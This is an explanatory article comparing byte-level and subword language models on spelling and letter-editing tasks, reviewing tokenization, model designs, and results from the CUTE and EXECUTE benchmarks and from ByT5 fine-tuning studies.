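# How byte-level and subword language models compare on spelling and character manipulation

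## Subword tokens, bytes and what each lets a model see

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It computes with numbers, so its developers must first decide which pieces of text get their own number. Most choose subword tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole common words, from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Some researchers instead choose bytes, the units in which computers store text. In English, one letter is one byte. The difference is clearest in tasks a child can do, such as spelling a word, removing a letter or swapping two letters. A subword model receives a word without its individual letters, while a byte-level model receives each letter, though how much that helps is an open question.

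### How a common word becomes one number

Most developers build the token list with byte-pair encoding, which Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle call the de facto standard in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). It began as a compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) for translation systems whose fixed vocabularies could not cover rare words.

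The procedure starts by splitting every word in the training text into single characters, with a marker at the end of the word. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats from the counting step. The finished vocabulary has one entry for each original character and one for each merge, so the designer chooses only the number of merges.

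Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with a dictionary of the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to the end-of-word marker, the next two build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth builds a word-final "er". The word "lower" is not in this dictionary. It starts as five letters and a marker, and applying the learned merges in order reduces it to two tokens, "low" and "er". With tens of thousands of merges on real text, each frequent word becomes a single token.

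Many current models start from the 256 possible byte values instead of the characters that Sennrich and colleagues started from, so they can encode any text. This variant is called byte-level byte-pair encoding, which is a confusing name because a model that uses it is still a subword model. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The vocabulary has 248,320 entries, of which 256 are single bytes and the rest are longer sequences produced by merging. English text averages 4.35 bytes per token in this vocabulary.

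### "There" as one token and as five bytes

Suppose a vocabulary holds "there" as entry 4,000, an arbitrary number that differs between vocabularies. The model uses this number to look up an embedding, a row of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. In Qwen3.8-27B, each row has 5,120 numbers. Training sets these values, and no part of the row is reserved for spelling. "There" and "three" contain exactly the same letters, but a subword model that has both words as single tokens represents them with two different rows, and nothing in the input indicates that they share any letters.

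A byte-level model receives "there" as 116, 104, 101, 114, 101. The letter "e" is 101 in both positions and wherever the instruction mentions it.

To delete every "e" from "there", the byte-level model can copy 116 and 104, skip 101, copy 114, skip the second 101 and stop, which leaves "thr". The subword model can learn to do this too, but its input doesn't show how tokens are spelled. It must have learned that entry 4,000 spells t-h-e-r-e, and that the separate token for "e" in the instruction matches the third and fifth letters. It must also have learned which token or tokens spell "thr", because its answer has to be in tokens too.

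### Access, spelling knowledge and manipulation

Whether a model "understands letters" can refer to three abilities that people often conflate: access, spelling knowledge and manipulation. Access means the letters are in the input. Spelling knowledge means the model can work out which letters a token contains, whether or not it received them. Manipulation means changing the letters, such as by deleting, inserting or swapping them. Byte-level models have access by design, so they don't need stored spelling knowledge for words in the prompt. They still have to learn manipulation, because access alone doesn't teach it. To swap two letters, a model must find both, write each in the other's place and copy everything else correctly.

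Subword models learn a fair amount about spelling without direct access to the letters in their tokens. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small classifier to decide from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. They matched the token lengths of positive and negative examples, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier reached 84.0% on embeddings from GPT-J, 75.5% on those from GPT-2, and 66.7% on those from nanoGPT, a small model they trained themselves. Accuracy was higher on short tokens. In nanoGPT, it was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

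Sato and Sasano altered the training text to find out how a model learns about spelling without seeing letters. One source is the link between form and meaning. With whole words as tokens, the classifier scored 61.2%. They then replaced each word's spelling with a fixed random string, which kept grammar and sentence meaning intact but removed any resemblance between related words such as "dreams" and "dreaming". The score dropped to 50.0%, which is chance.

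The tokenizer itself also gives a model some information about letters. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the text at random, so that there was no English left to learn, a model with byte-pair encoding still scored 58.2%. This happens because of the merge rules. If the merge of "b" and "c" comes early in the list, those letters usually end up inside one token, so a token ending in "b" seldom comes before one starting with "c". By learning which tokens follow which, a model therefore learns something about their first and last letters. Sato and Sasano also tested a tokenizer whose merge rules they wrote by hand. Accuracy was 62.4%, and it fell to 50.1% when they substituted random tokens after segmentation.

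Detecting that a token contains an "e" is a weak form of spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested complete spelling. They gave four models of roughly seven billion parameters three worked examples, then asked for the letters of a single token of at least five letters. An answer counted only if the whole string was right. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly and Amber 6.7B 58.86%. The test tokens came from each model's own vocabulary, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that spelling ability varies a lot among subword models of similar size.

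The letters were mostly absent from the embeddings. In three of the four models, a classifier could recover the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The remaining letters became readable only in later layers, a little under halfway through the network in Llama 3 8B. So a subword model has to reconstruct a word's spelling during its computation before it can use the letters for anything else. This may help explain why models that spell a word correctly often fail to name the letter at a given position in it, a result from earlier studies that Hiraoka and Inui call a paradox.

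### Bytes and characters outside English

English letters take one byte each in UTF-8, the encoding of nearly all text on the web. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. *RFC 3629* (Yergeau, 2003), which specifies UTF-8, encodes each character as one to four bytes. It keeps the single-byte values of the old ASCII set, which covers the unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. The accented letter in "café" takes two bytes, so the word has four letters but five bytes.

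A Chinese character takes three bytes. To delete 中, which is encoded as 228, 184, 173, a byte-level model must remove exactly those three numbers, since leaving one behind produces invalid text. The model's input units are therefore smaller than a character, and it has to learn where one character ends and the next begins. Subword input shows characters more directly in Chinese than in English. Zhang and colleagues found that 64% of Qwen3.8's tokens on Chinese Wikipedia were single characters, so a subword model often receives a character as one unit. Neither input shows how a character sounds or how many strokes it has. Results about letters in English words therefore don't automatically carry over to other scripts.

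### What bytes cost

Text is about four times as long in bytes as in subword tokens. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) introduced a family of byte-level models of the same name. It reports an average of 4.1 bytes per token over a large multilingual corpus, ranging from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. Gigant and colleagues measured 4.75 for English web text with Llama 3's tokenizer.

Longer sequences take more computation in a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position draws information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The computation for attention grows with the square of the length. In big models, though, most of the computation is in the feed-forward step, which accounts for more than 98% of the total in models the size of GPT-3, according to *MEGABYTE*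 (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023). In such models, four times as many positions means roughly four times the arithmetic for the same text.

A byte-level model with a fixed training budget therefore gets through about a quarter as much text as a subword model. Gigant and colleagues tried to isolate this effect in a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. For the first 50,000 training steps they fed it bytes in chunks of four, so that it covered text four times as fast, and then went back to single bytes. It soon overtook an ordinary byte-level model trained for the same number of steps. Much of the advantage of subword tokens therefore seems to come from training on more text.

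Some of the extra computation is useful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level and subword models of many sizes and compared how well they predicted held-out text. The byte-level models were better when parameter counts were equal, but the subword models were always better when training compute was equal. The byte-level models also had two training aids that the subword models lacked. When Wang and colleagues gave the subword models more computation by running the text through the same layers four times, most of the byte-level models' advantage at equal size disappeared. Comparing models of the same size therefore favors byte-level models.

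Byte-level models are also slower to use. Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B to bytes and ran both versions on the same hardware. Each step of the byte version took as long as before but produced only a third to a fifth as much text. Chinese output slowed to about a quarter of the original speed, and reading a prompt of 64,000 bytes took 6.5 times as long.

### Flat and hierarchical designs

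ByT5 processes byte sequences at their full length and otherwise changes as little as possible from mT5, a multilingual subword model with an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output one unit at a time. Xue and colleagues replaced mT5's subword vocabulary with the 256 byte values and three special codes. The vocabulary takes up 66% of all parameters in mT5-Base but only 0.1% in the ByT5 model of the same size, and they used the freed parameters to widen the layers. They also made the encoder three times as deep as the decoder because this worked better for bytes. ByT5-Large has 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, while mT5-Large has 24 of each. In pretraining, ByT5 fills in gaps that average 20 bytes, while mT5 fills in gaps of about three tokens. Every layer processes every byte, which makes ByT5 a flat byte model.

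MegaByte, a hierarchical byte model by Yu and colleagues, groups bytes into patches of a fixed length, for instance eight bytes, and runs most of its computation on the patches. It joins the embeddings of the bytes in each patch end to end, and a large global model processes the resulting sequence of patches. A small local model then uses the global model's output to predict the next patch one byte at a time, so that each byte can depend on the earlier ones in the patch. If the system predicted all the bytes of a patch independently, and "cat" and "dog" were equally likely, it would also produce "cag" and "dot".

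Processing a text of T bytes in patches of P bytes takes about 2T(G/P + L) operations, where G and L are the numbers of parameters in the global and local models. With patches of eight bytes, the global model needs an eighth of the operations it would need if it ran on every byte. Yu and colleagues justify the small local model by pointing out that most bytes are easy to predict, such as those that finish a word after its first few letters.

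Fixed-length patches can split the same word differently depending on where it starts. With four-byte patches, "there" splits into "ther" and "e" if it starts at a patch boundary, and into "th" and "ere" if it starts two bytes later. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have to relearn a word at each offset, and they tried adding layers that mix neighbouring bytes before dividing them into patches.

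The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) groups bytes into patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. A small byte-level model assigns a probability p to each possible next byte. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is near zero when one byte is almost certain and high when many are plausible. A new patch begins where the entropy rises above a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and gets its own patch. The following "e" starts another patch, which runs to the end of the name because the remaining bytes are predictable. Raising the threshold makes patches longer, so the model needs less compute. Pagnoni and colleagues tried average patch lengths of up to eight bytes.

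The design places a small encoder and a small decoder, which work on bytes, around a large Transformer that works on patches. The encoder gives each byte an embedding, adds information about the sequences of three to eight bytes ending at that byte, and pools the bytes of each patch into one representation. The decoder then combines the large model's output with the encoder's byte representations and writes the next bytes. These byte representations matter for spelling because they give the decoder information about individual letters without passing through the large model. Pagnoni and colleagues stress that tokens, by contrast, give a model no direct access to the underlying bytes.

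Still, such a model has limited access to individual bytes. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, describe the typical layout as one layer on bytes, 16 to 32 on larger units, and four to nine on bytes again, and they argue that this limits what the model can do with letters. The layout does speed up training. Among the 24-layer models they trained, the hierarchical ones trained 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the flat byte model, and the subword model trained 3.2 times as fast.

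## The CUTE and EXECUTE tests and how subword models score on them

*CUTE* (Character-level Understanding of Tokens Evaluation; Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) measured how well 13 subword models handle letters, using 14 short English tasks that are trivial for anyone who can see the letters. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) extended the benchmark to more languages and scripts. The subword models in these studies could spell nearly any common English word but often failed to edit its letters. The largest models failed much less often in scripts where tokens are short.

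### The fourteen tasks

The table shows one item for each task. The similarity items are illustrations, and the rest come from EXECUTE, which kept the other 12 tasks of CUTE.

| Operation | Character task | Word task |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "there" → "t h e r e" | none |
| Inverse spelling | "t h e r e" → "there" | none |
| Containment | Is there a "c" in "there"? → No | Is there a "the" in "the sky is blue"? → Yes |
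| Similarity | Is "house" or "pony" closer to "horse" in spelling? → "house" | Is "house" or "pony" closer to "horse" in meaning? → "pony" |
| Insertion | Add "b" after every "e" in "there" → "thebreb" | Add "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue" → "the is sky is blue" |
| Deletion | Delete every "e" in "there" → "thr" | Delete every "the" in "the sky is blue" → "sky is blue" |
| Substitution | Replace every "e" with "a" in "there" → "thara" | Replace every "the" with "is" in "the sky is blue" → "is sky is blue" |
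| Swapping | Swap "t" and "r" in "there" → "rhete" | Swap "the" and "is" in "the sky is blue" → "is sky the blue" |

Insertion, deletion and substitution apply to every occurrence, so a model that changes only the first "e" and writes "thebre" gets no credit. Edman and colleagues regard the four edits as the basic steps in ordinary text changes. For example, people insert letters when they stretch "yay" into "yaaay" and substitute one when they change the American "defense" to the British "defence".

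The word tasks serve as a control. A subword model usually receives each word of a simple sentence as a separate token, so its input already separates the units it has to edit. If it can add "is" after every "the" but not "b" after every "e", it can follow the instruction, and its difficulty is with the letters. The control is imperfect because the word and letter tasks also differ in what the model must write. An edited sentence still consists of familiar words, even if their order is odd, while "thebreb" is a string the model has probably never produced before.

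The similarity tasks are a less closely matched pair. One tests spelling and the other tests meaning, so success on the meaning task doesn't prove that a model understood the spelling task.

Many later papers report only an average over all the tasks, which can be misleading. Six of CUTE's 14 tasks involve no letters at all: the five word tasks and semantic similarity. A model that gets full marks on those six and on both spelling tasks, guesses on letter containment and orthographic similarity, and fails every letter edit would still average 64%. On EXECUTE, which has no similarity tasks, the same pattern gives 62.5%. Because a model can average over 60% without being able to edit letters at all, the scores on individual tasks are much more informative.

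### Words, prompts and scoring

For most character tasks in *CUTE*, Edman and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, taken from a list based on a huge Google collection of web text. The first spelling item in the Hugging Face dataset, for example, is "the". Frequent words are the most likely to be single tokens, which suits a benchmark meant to test whether a model knows what is inside a token. Edman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice also makes the benchmark fairly easy, since models have more opportunity to learn the spelling of common words than of rare ones.

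The sentences for the word tasks come from TinyStories, a collection of stories that a language model wrote for three- and four-year-olds. Each sentence has three to ten words, about as many as the test words have letters. In the swapping tasks, the two items being swapped must each occur exactly once. Swapping "e" and "g" in "engineering", for example, would be ambiguous because both letters appear more than once.

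Different models have different vocabularies, so some split a few of the test words into several tokens. To see whether this affected the scores, Edman and colleagues recalculated them without those words. The median change for each model was at most half a percentage point, and the largest change on any task was about 3.5 points. Splitting a common word into about two tokens evidently doesn't make its letters much easier for a model to handle.

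Each prompt contains an instruction, four solved examples and one new question. For spelling, the examples are "alphabet", "hello", "zebra" and "tongue", each followed by its letters separated by spaces. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues from there. The examples show the expected format without changing the model's parameters. The test measures direct answers, since the prompt contains nothing that would lead the model to work through the letters first.

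A script scores answers by exact match. It takes the text up to the closing quotation mark, so anything after the answer doesn't affect the score. It also discards an introduction such as "Sure, I can do that" if the model then starts the answer again. Other departures from the format count as errors. A model that spells "hello" as "H-E-L-L-O" scores zero on that item, even though the letters are correct. Some scores therefore understate a model's ability, and Edman and colleagues published all the outputs so that others could check them.

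Chance level is 50% on the four tasks with two possible answers (the two containment tasks and the two similarity tasks) and effectively zero on the others. A score of 60% is therefore weak on containment but shows real ability on deletion.

### How the similarity pairs work

The measure of spelling similarity is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. "Horse" becomes "house" if "r" changes to "u", so the distance is 1. The distance from "horse" to "pony" is 4, because "h", "r" and "s" change to "p", "n" and "y", and "e" is deleted.

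A distance of 1 means more in a short word than in a long one, so the benchmark uses a normalized version. A common way to normalize is to divide the distance by the length of the longer word and subtract the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer word

This gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for "horse" and "house", and 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 for "horse" and "pony".

Edman and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with fastText, an older system that assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word appears. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 when the words occur in similar contexts. The candidate that is close in spelling must have a spelling similarity of at least 0.7 and a cosine of at most 0.2. The candidate that is close in meaning must have a cosine of at least 0.5 and a spelling similarity of at most 0.3. These thresholds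 exclude doubtful cases such as "there" and "three" as a pair close in spelling, because they contain the same letters but the distance between them is 2, which gives a similarity of only 0.6.

Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so pairs such as "good" and "bad" can pass the test for meaning. The prompt therefore refers to the more semantically related word instead of the one "closer in meaning". The spelling prompt uses the term "Levenshtein distance", which a model might not interpret correctly. Edman and colleagues also tried "closer in edit distance" and "closer in spelling" and got very similar results, so the technical term probably doesn't cause the low scores.

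### What the models of 2024 could do

The 13 models, all now several generations old, had between 7 billion and 132 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Aya and Command-R. Most of them spelled words almost perfectly and were only slightly worse at joining letters back into a word. Edman and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar tasks in training, though the researchers knew of no training set with explicit spelling exercises.

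On containment, the models did well when asked whether a sentence contains a word, but much worse when asked whether a word contains a letter. A model that can write out "t h e r e" can still be wrong about whether the word contains a "c", because when it answers "yes" or "no" immediately, it has to recover the letters and check them while computing a single token. Hiraoka and Inui found that a word's later letters become readable only partway through the network, which fits this explanation because it leaves fewer layers for the check.

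All the models except the smallest Aya model chose the word closer in meaning 76% to 93% of the time. On spelling similarity, all but Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models scored near or below chance. The design of the pairs may explain the scores below chance. The wrong answer is always a word with a related meaning, so a model that chooses by meaning even when asked about spelling would score close to 0%, not 50%. Edman and colleagues couldn't say why Command-R+ and Llama 3 did better. Size alone doesn't explain it, since DBRX, the largest model in the study, didn't beat chance.

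The differences were largest for the edits. Command-R+, which has 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 points lower on inserting letters than on inserting words, the widest gap in the study. It was much better at deletion, getting 72% of the letter items right. Larger models generally did better, and Edman and colleagues thought scaling might soon make deletion and substitution manageable, but they were less hopeful about insertion and swapping. Vocabulary size, which ranged from 32,000 to 256,000 entries, had no visible effect.

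### Larger and newer models

The English part of EXECUTE shows in more detail how model size affects scores. Edman and colleagues used new word lists and examples, but these changes made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.9% on EXECUTE and 62.8% on CUTE over the 12 tasks that the benchmarks share. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, with the letter score first and the word score second.

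| Model | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 / 48.2 | 56.1 / 76.2 | 39.3 / 94.1 | 6.6 / 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9 / 94.9 | 68.3 / 97.1 | 53.5 / 98.1 | 14.9 / 91.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 / 86.7 | 58.5 / 53.7 | 35.4 / 94.9 | 6.9 / 66.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.8 / 96.8 | 80.4 / 77.7 | 60.5 / 97.9 | 8.9 / 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 / 70.2 | 56.8 / 78.5 | 29.0 / 92.9 | 3.2 / 34.7 |
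| Qwen 2.5 32B | 15.9 / 97.6 | 70.5 / 95.7 | 52.1 / 99.0 | 11.5 / 92.4 |

Scores on deletion and substitution improve considerably with model size. Gemma 2 27B even deletes letters slightly better than it deletes words. Scores on insertion and swapping barely change, and in three of the five model families that Edman and colleagues tested (Gemma 2, Aya Expanse and Mistral), the larger model was worse at inserting letters than the smaller one.

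Size helps much more with inserting words than with inserting characters, so the gap between the two versions of the task grows from 44 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 84 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model inserts words almost perfectly, so a general weakness at following instructions can't explain why it almost always fails to insert characters, which aren't separate units in its input.

The role of training data is less clear. In 2024, Edman and colleagues thought more data helped, mainly because Llama 3 did better than Llama 2. The EXECUTE results didn't support this. Among its three models with seven to nine billion parameters and known data sizes, average scores across all eight languages fell as training data increased: 62.8% for Gemma 2 (8 trillion tokens), 59.6% for Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) and 54.9% for Qwen 2.5 (18 trillion). In English alone they were nearly level, at 64.8%, 61.9%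 and 62.1%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is inconclusive. Llama 3.1 70B and its successor, Llama 3.3, make a better comparison because they are the same size. Llama 3.3 is better on standard benchmarks, but it scored 75.2% on English EXECUTE, against 75.7% for the older model.

Scores from 2026 suggest that newer subword models still have trouble when they answer without reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues tested the original Qwen3.8-27B this way on CUTE, and it averaged 75.2%. It got 67.5% of the letter deletions right, 37.2% of the substitutions, 21.2% of the insertions and 11.0% of the swaps. The older and slightly larger Qwen 2.5 32B did about as well on EXECUTE's deletions and swaps, worse on insertions and better on substitutions. The comparison is rough because the word lists and examples differ, but it shows no large improvement in the newer model.

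Qwen3.8-27B also scored 68.0% on orthographic similarity. This is clearly above chance, but a model would get the same score by answering 36% of the questions correctly and choosing at random on the rest.

*PACUTE* (Montalan, Africa and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Filipino word structure, includes 1,400 CUTE items as a control. Gemma 3 scored 51.4% with 4 billion parameters, 72.7% with 12 billion and 77.2% with 27 billion. The prompt asks for a short reflection before the answer, which gives the model a chance to write out the letters, so these aren't strictly direct answers. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.5 got all the Filipino letter edits right under a lenient scoring rule, so the weakness of direct answers doesn't extend to every way of using a subword model.

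### Random consonants in place of words

The results so far come only from subword models, so they can't show that the tokens cause the failures. In 2024, Edman and colleagues wanted to test a byte-level model too, but they knew of none that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. The closest candidate was the largest ByT5, with 13 billion parameters, but its heavy encoder and smaller decoder made it a poor match for the other models. Training a comparable byte-level model themselves would have taken about five times as long as training a subword model.

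One experiment replaced the ordinary test words with strings of random consonants, such as "fxqg". These strings are rare because nearly every English word has a vowel, so no tokenizer has a single entry for them, and it has to build them from short pieces. The random strings averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words, so the models received them almost letter by letter.

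The models did at least as well as before on every character task in the experiment except inverse spelling. On that task, some models turned random letters into real words. Given "c q n r w", one model wrote "conquer", as if it were filling in missing vowels. Llama 3 70B did this especially often, and its score fell the most.

Wang and colleagues later found a much larger gap between real words and random strings in subword models they trained themselves. Their smallest subword model inserted letters correctly 17.3% of the time in real words and 79.4% of the time in random strings. For deletion, the figures were 24.1% and 95.4%. Their largest subword model scored 31.5% and 95.1% on insertion. The same models inserted whole words correctly more than 97% of the time, so they could clearly perform insertion.

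Edman and colleagues concluded that a truly character-level model would probably do best. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because random strings differ from words in more than token length. They also have no meaning or familiar spelling that could bias the model's answer toward a real word. The "conquer" mistake shows that this bias exists. If it also causes errors in letter edits, the model improves on random strings partly because they don't trigger it, and byte input might not remove it. A byte-level model also learns frequent words, as frequent sequences of bytes, so it could be just as likely to write "there" when the correct answer is "thebreb".

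### From Russian to eight languages

The first test outside English was CUTE-Rus, a Russian version that Edman and colleagues included in the 2024 study. They machine-translated the stories and took the words from a Wiktionary frequency list. They kept the instructions in English and put Russian words in the examples, because most models did better that way than with fully Russian prompts.

In Russian, as in English, the models were generally worse with letters than with words. The main difference was in spelling, where Llama 3.1 8B got 99.8% of the English words right but only 64.5% of the Russian ones. Aya did better than most, which Edman and colleagues attribute to its extra instruction tuning in several languages. Some similarity items were doubtful because it was hard to set thresholds that didn't exclude too many Russian pairs. In one, the model has to choose whether the word for "community"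 or the word for "joint" is closer in meaning to the word for "common".

For EXECUTE, Edman and colleagues dropped the similarity tasks because setting suitable thresholds would have required word vectors and fluent speakers for every language. The remaining 12 tasks need only a collection of translated stories. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 5,000 English stories into Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian, and had fluent speakers check that most of the translations were sound. A program first marked the word boundaries in Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. In Hindi, a letter and any signs attached to it count as one character.

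The four worked examples were now generated automatically. To show that every occurrence of a letter has to change, at least two had to use a word with a repeated letter, except in Chinese, where repeated characters are rare. In the containment tasks, two answers were "yes" and two were "no", because models tend to repeat whichever answer they see more often.

Edman and colleagues noticed that languages with similar numbers of characters per word and per token had similar results. Letter insertion shows this pattern clearly. The next table lists Llama 3.3 70B's letter insertion scores in seven languages, ordered by the average number of characters per token across the tokenizers of the five model families.

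| Language | Characters per word | Characters per token | Letter insertion | Word insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.04 | 3.05 | 13.5 | 96.6 |
| Arabic | 4.63 | 1.90 | 17.8 | 96.4 |
| Hindi | 3.66 | 1.31 | 32.9 | 47.6 |
| Korean | 3.38 | 1.25 | 60.8 | 94.1 |
| Japanese | 1.54 | 1.22 | 77.6 | 47.2 |
| Chinese | 1.51 | 1.20 | 92.6 | 47.5 |
| Amharic | 3.71 | 0.48 | 97.8 | 92.8 |

Models insert characters more accurately when each token contains fewer of them. In Chinese, where many tokens are single characters, models insert characters nearly twice as accurately as words. One reason is that a Chinese word often consists of two or more tokens, so the model has to treat several tokens as a unit in the word task rather than the character task.

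The languages in this table differ in word length as well as token length. Chinese and Japanese words average about one and a half characters, so there are few characters to get wrong. Hindi, Korean, Japanese and Chinese have almost the same number of characters per token, but their letter scores range from 33% to 93%. Korean and Amharic are more useful comparisons with English because their words are nearly as long as English words, and Llama 3.3 was still far better at inserting characters in both than in English.

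Spelling does not follow this pattern. Llama 3.3 spelled 99.5% of the English words correctly, but only 81.0% of the Arabic, 73.4% of the Korean and 71.3% of the Hindi words. It was much worse at listing a word's characters in Korean than in English, even though it was much better at inserting one. A high spelling score therefore appears to be a poor predictor of whether a model can edit text.

EXECUTE also tests units smaller than a character. Chinese characters consist of components called radicals, and Korean ones consist of letters for sounds, called jamo. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, broke only 16.4% of the Chinese characters into the right radicals and combined 22.8% of the sets of radicals into the right character. Korean was easier, with a best score of 66.4% for splitting characters into jamo. A model that receives each character as a separate token can therefore move characters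 around and still do poorly at identifying their components.

### Amharic and what bytes have to do with it

Llama 3.3 averaged 96.4% on the Amharic tasks, compared with 75.2% in English, even though Amharic has far less text on the web than the other seven languages and most models have learned little of it. In Amharic, it got 97.8% of the letter insertions and 93.7% of the letter swaps right, while subword models fail at both operations in English.

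The likely reason is that Amharic is too rare in the training text for the tokenizer to have many merged entries for it. The tokenizer instead encodes most Amharic characters as three single-byte tokens each, so a subword model receives almost the same input as a byte-level model on this text.

Results were similar for Tamazight and Santali, which models also process as bytes because no widely used language shares their scripts. Llama 3.3 averaged 95.6% on Tamazight and 95.2% on Santali.

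Byte-level input wasn't enough for smaller models to do well, though. Llama 3.1 8B had the same Amharic input as Llama 3.1 70B but got only 26.1% of the letter insertions right, against 92.3% for the larger model. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 41.9% and spelled less than 1% of the words correctly. The largest models seem to have learned general procedures for copying and editing sequences, which they can use when the units are visible. The smaller ones apparently haven't learned these procedures well enough.

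Edman and colleagues' second explanation is that models do well in Amharic because they have learned so little of it. Such a model doesn't strongly favor any particular next word, so it isn't biased against a correct but meaningless string. To separate this from the effect of bytes, they ran two further tests with Llama 3.3 in English. In one, they replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character, which turned the text into bytes but also made the English unrecognizable. In the other, they kept the Latin letters but forced the tokenizer to supply them one byte at a time.

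| Task | Ordinary English | English as single bytes | English in Amharic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 99.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Inverse spelling | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter insertion | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Letter deletion | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Letter substitution | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 |
| Letter swapping | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |
| Word insertion | 96.6 | 1.4 | 97.1 |

Splitting the text into single bytes raised scores on every letter-editing task, but only by 7 to 16 points. When the English was also disguised, scores rose to nearly 100%, even though each letter then took three tokens instead of one. If access to the letters were all that mattered, the undisguised bytes should have scored at least as well.

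This supports the idea that knowledge of English gets in the way, but the plain byte version was also handicapped because Llama 3.3 had rarely been trained on English in single-byte tokens, except perhaps in social media posts with odd capitals or spaces between letters. It often answered in that style or repeated one character over and over. As a result, it scored only 1.4% on word insertion and zero on inverse spelling, and the same problem must have lowered its scores on the letter edits. Edman and colleagues expect that a little training on such input would help considerably. The modest gains are therefore a poor estimate of what a model trained on English as bytes from the start could do.

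Edman and colleagues also predict that Amharic scores will fall as models train on more Amharic. They argue that models need both access to a language's characters and a way to set aside what they know of the language. In their later study, Edman and Fraser give more weight to the bytes, suggesting that Amharic scores are high because every layer of the model works on bytes. They take this as a reason to doubt hierarchical designs. The Byte Latent Transformer, which runs most of its layers on patches, averaged only 54.1% on CUTE.

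## ByT5 against T5 and mT5 after fine-tuning

Some of the earliest evidence on byte-level models and spelling, from 2021 and 2022, comes from ByT5, the flat byte model that Xue and colleagues built as a counterpart to mT5. ByT5 spelled words almost perfectly and did much better than mT5 on tasks that depend on spelling. Its advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when a task also depended on meaning.

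### Why researchers fine-tune ByT5

ByT5's pretraining teaches it only to fill gaps in text, so it hasn't learned to follow requests like "delete every e". T5, the English subword model on which mT5 is based, has an instruction-tuned version, FlanT5, trained on more than 1,800 language tasks, according to *Specialising and Analysing Instruction-Tuned and Byte-Level Language Models for Organic Reaction Prediction* (2024). ByT5 has no standard equivalent, so Edman and colleagues left it out of CUTE. Belouadi and Eger built a decoder-only version, ByGPT5, in 2023, but its base model has only 289 million parameters, according to *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025).

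Researchers therefore fine-tune ByT5 and a subword model, training each further on inputs and correct outputs for one task, and then test both on new inputs. This shows what each model can learn from examples. It doesn't show what a model does when it is only prompted, which is what CUTE measures, and a high score doesn't mean the model had the skill before fine-tuning. Edman and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve every model's performance on CUTE, but decided against it because developers can't add training data every time someone finds a new weakness.

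### Transliteration, pronunciation and inflection

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5 and mT5 on three single-word tasks. In transliteration, the model converts a word from Latin letters into the native script of one of 12 South Asian languages. In the pronunciation task, which covers 15 languages, it converts a written word into symbols for its sounds. In inflection, which covers 90 languages, it produces a requested form of a word, such as "ate" for the past tense of "eat".

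The table gives mT5's score first and ByT5's second. Lower is better for the two error rates, and higher is better for inflection.

| Size | Parameters | Transliteration: character error rate (%) | Pronunciation: words with an error (%) | Inflection: correct words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 million | 20.7 / 9.8 | 54.0 / 14.8 | 66.5 / 88.3 |
| Base | 582 million | 19.2 / 9.9 | 46.2 / 14.0 | 70.9 / 89.3 |
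| Large | 1.23 billion | 18.1 / 10.5 | 43.5 / 15.4 | 75.7 / 89.7 |
| XL | 3.74 billion | 17.3 / 10.6 | 42.0 / 14.7 | 77.4 / 89.9 |
| XXL | 12.9 billion | 16.6 / 9.6 | 40.1 / 13.8 | 78.0 / 90.9 |

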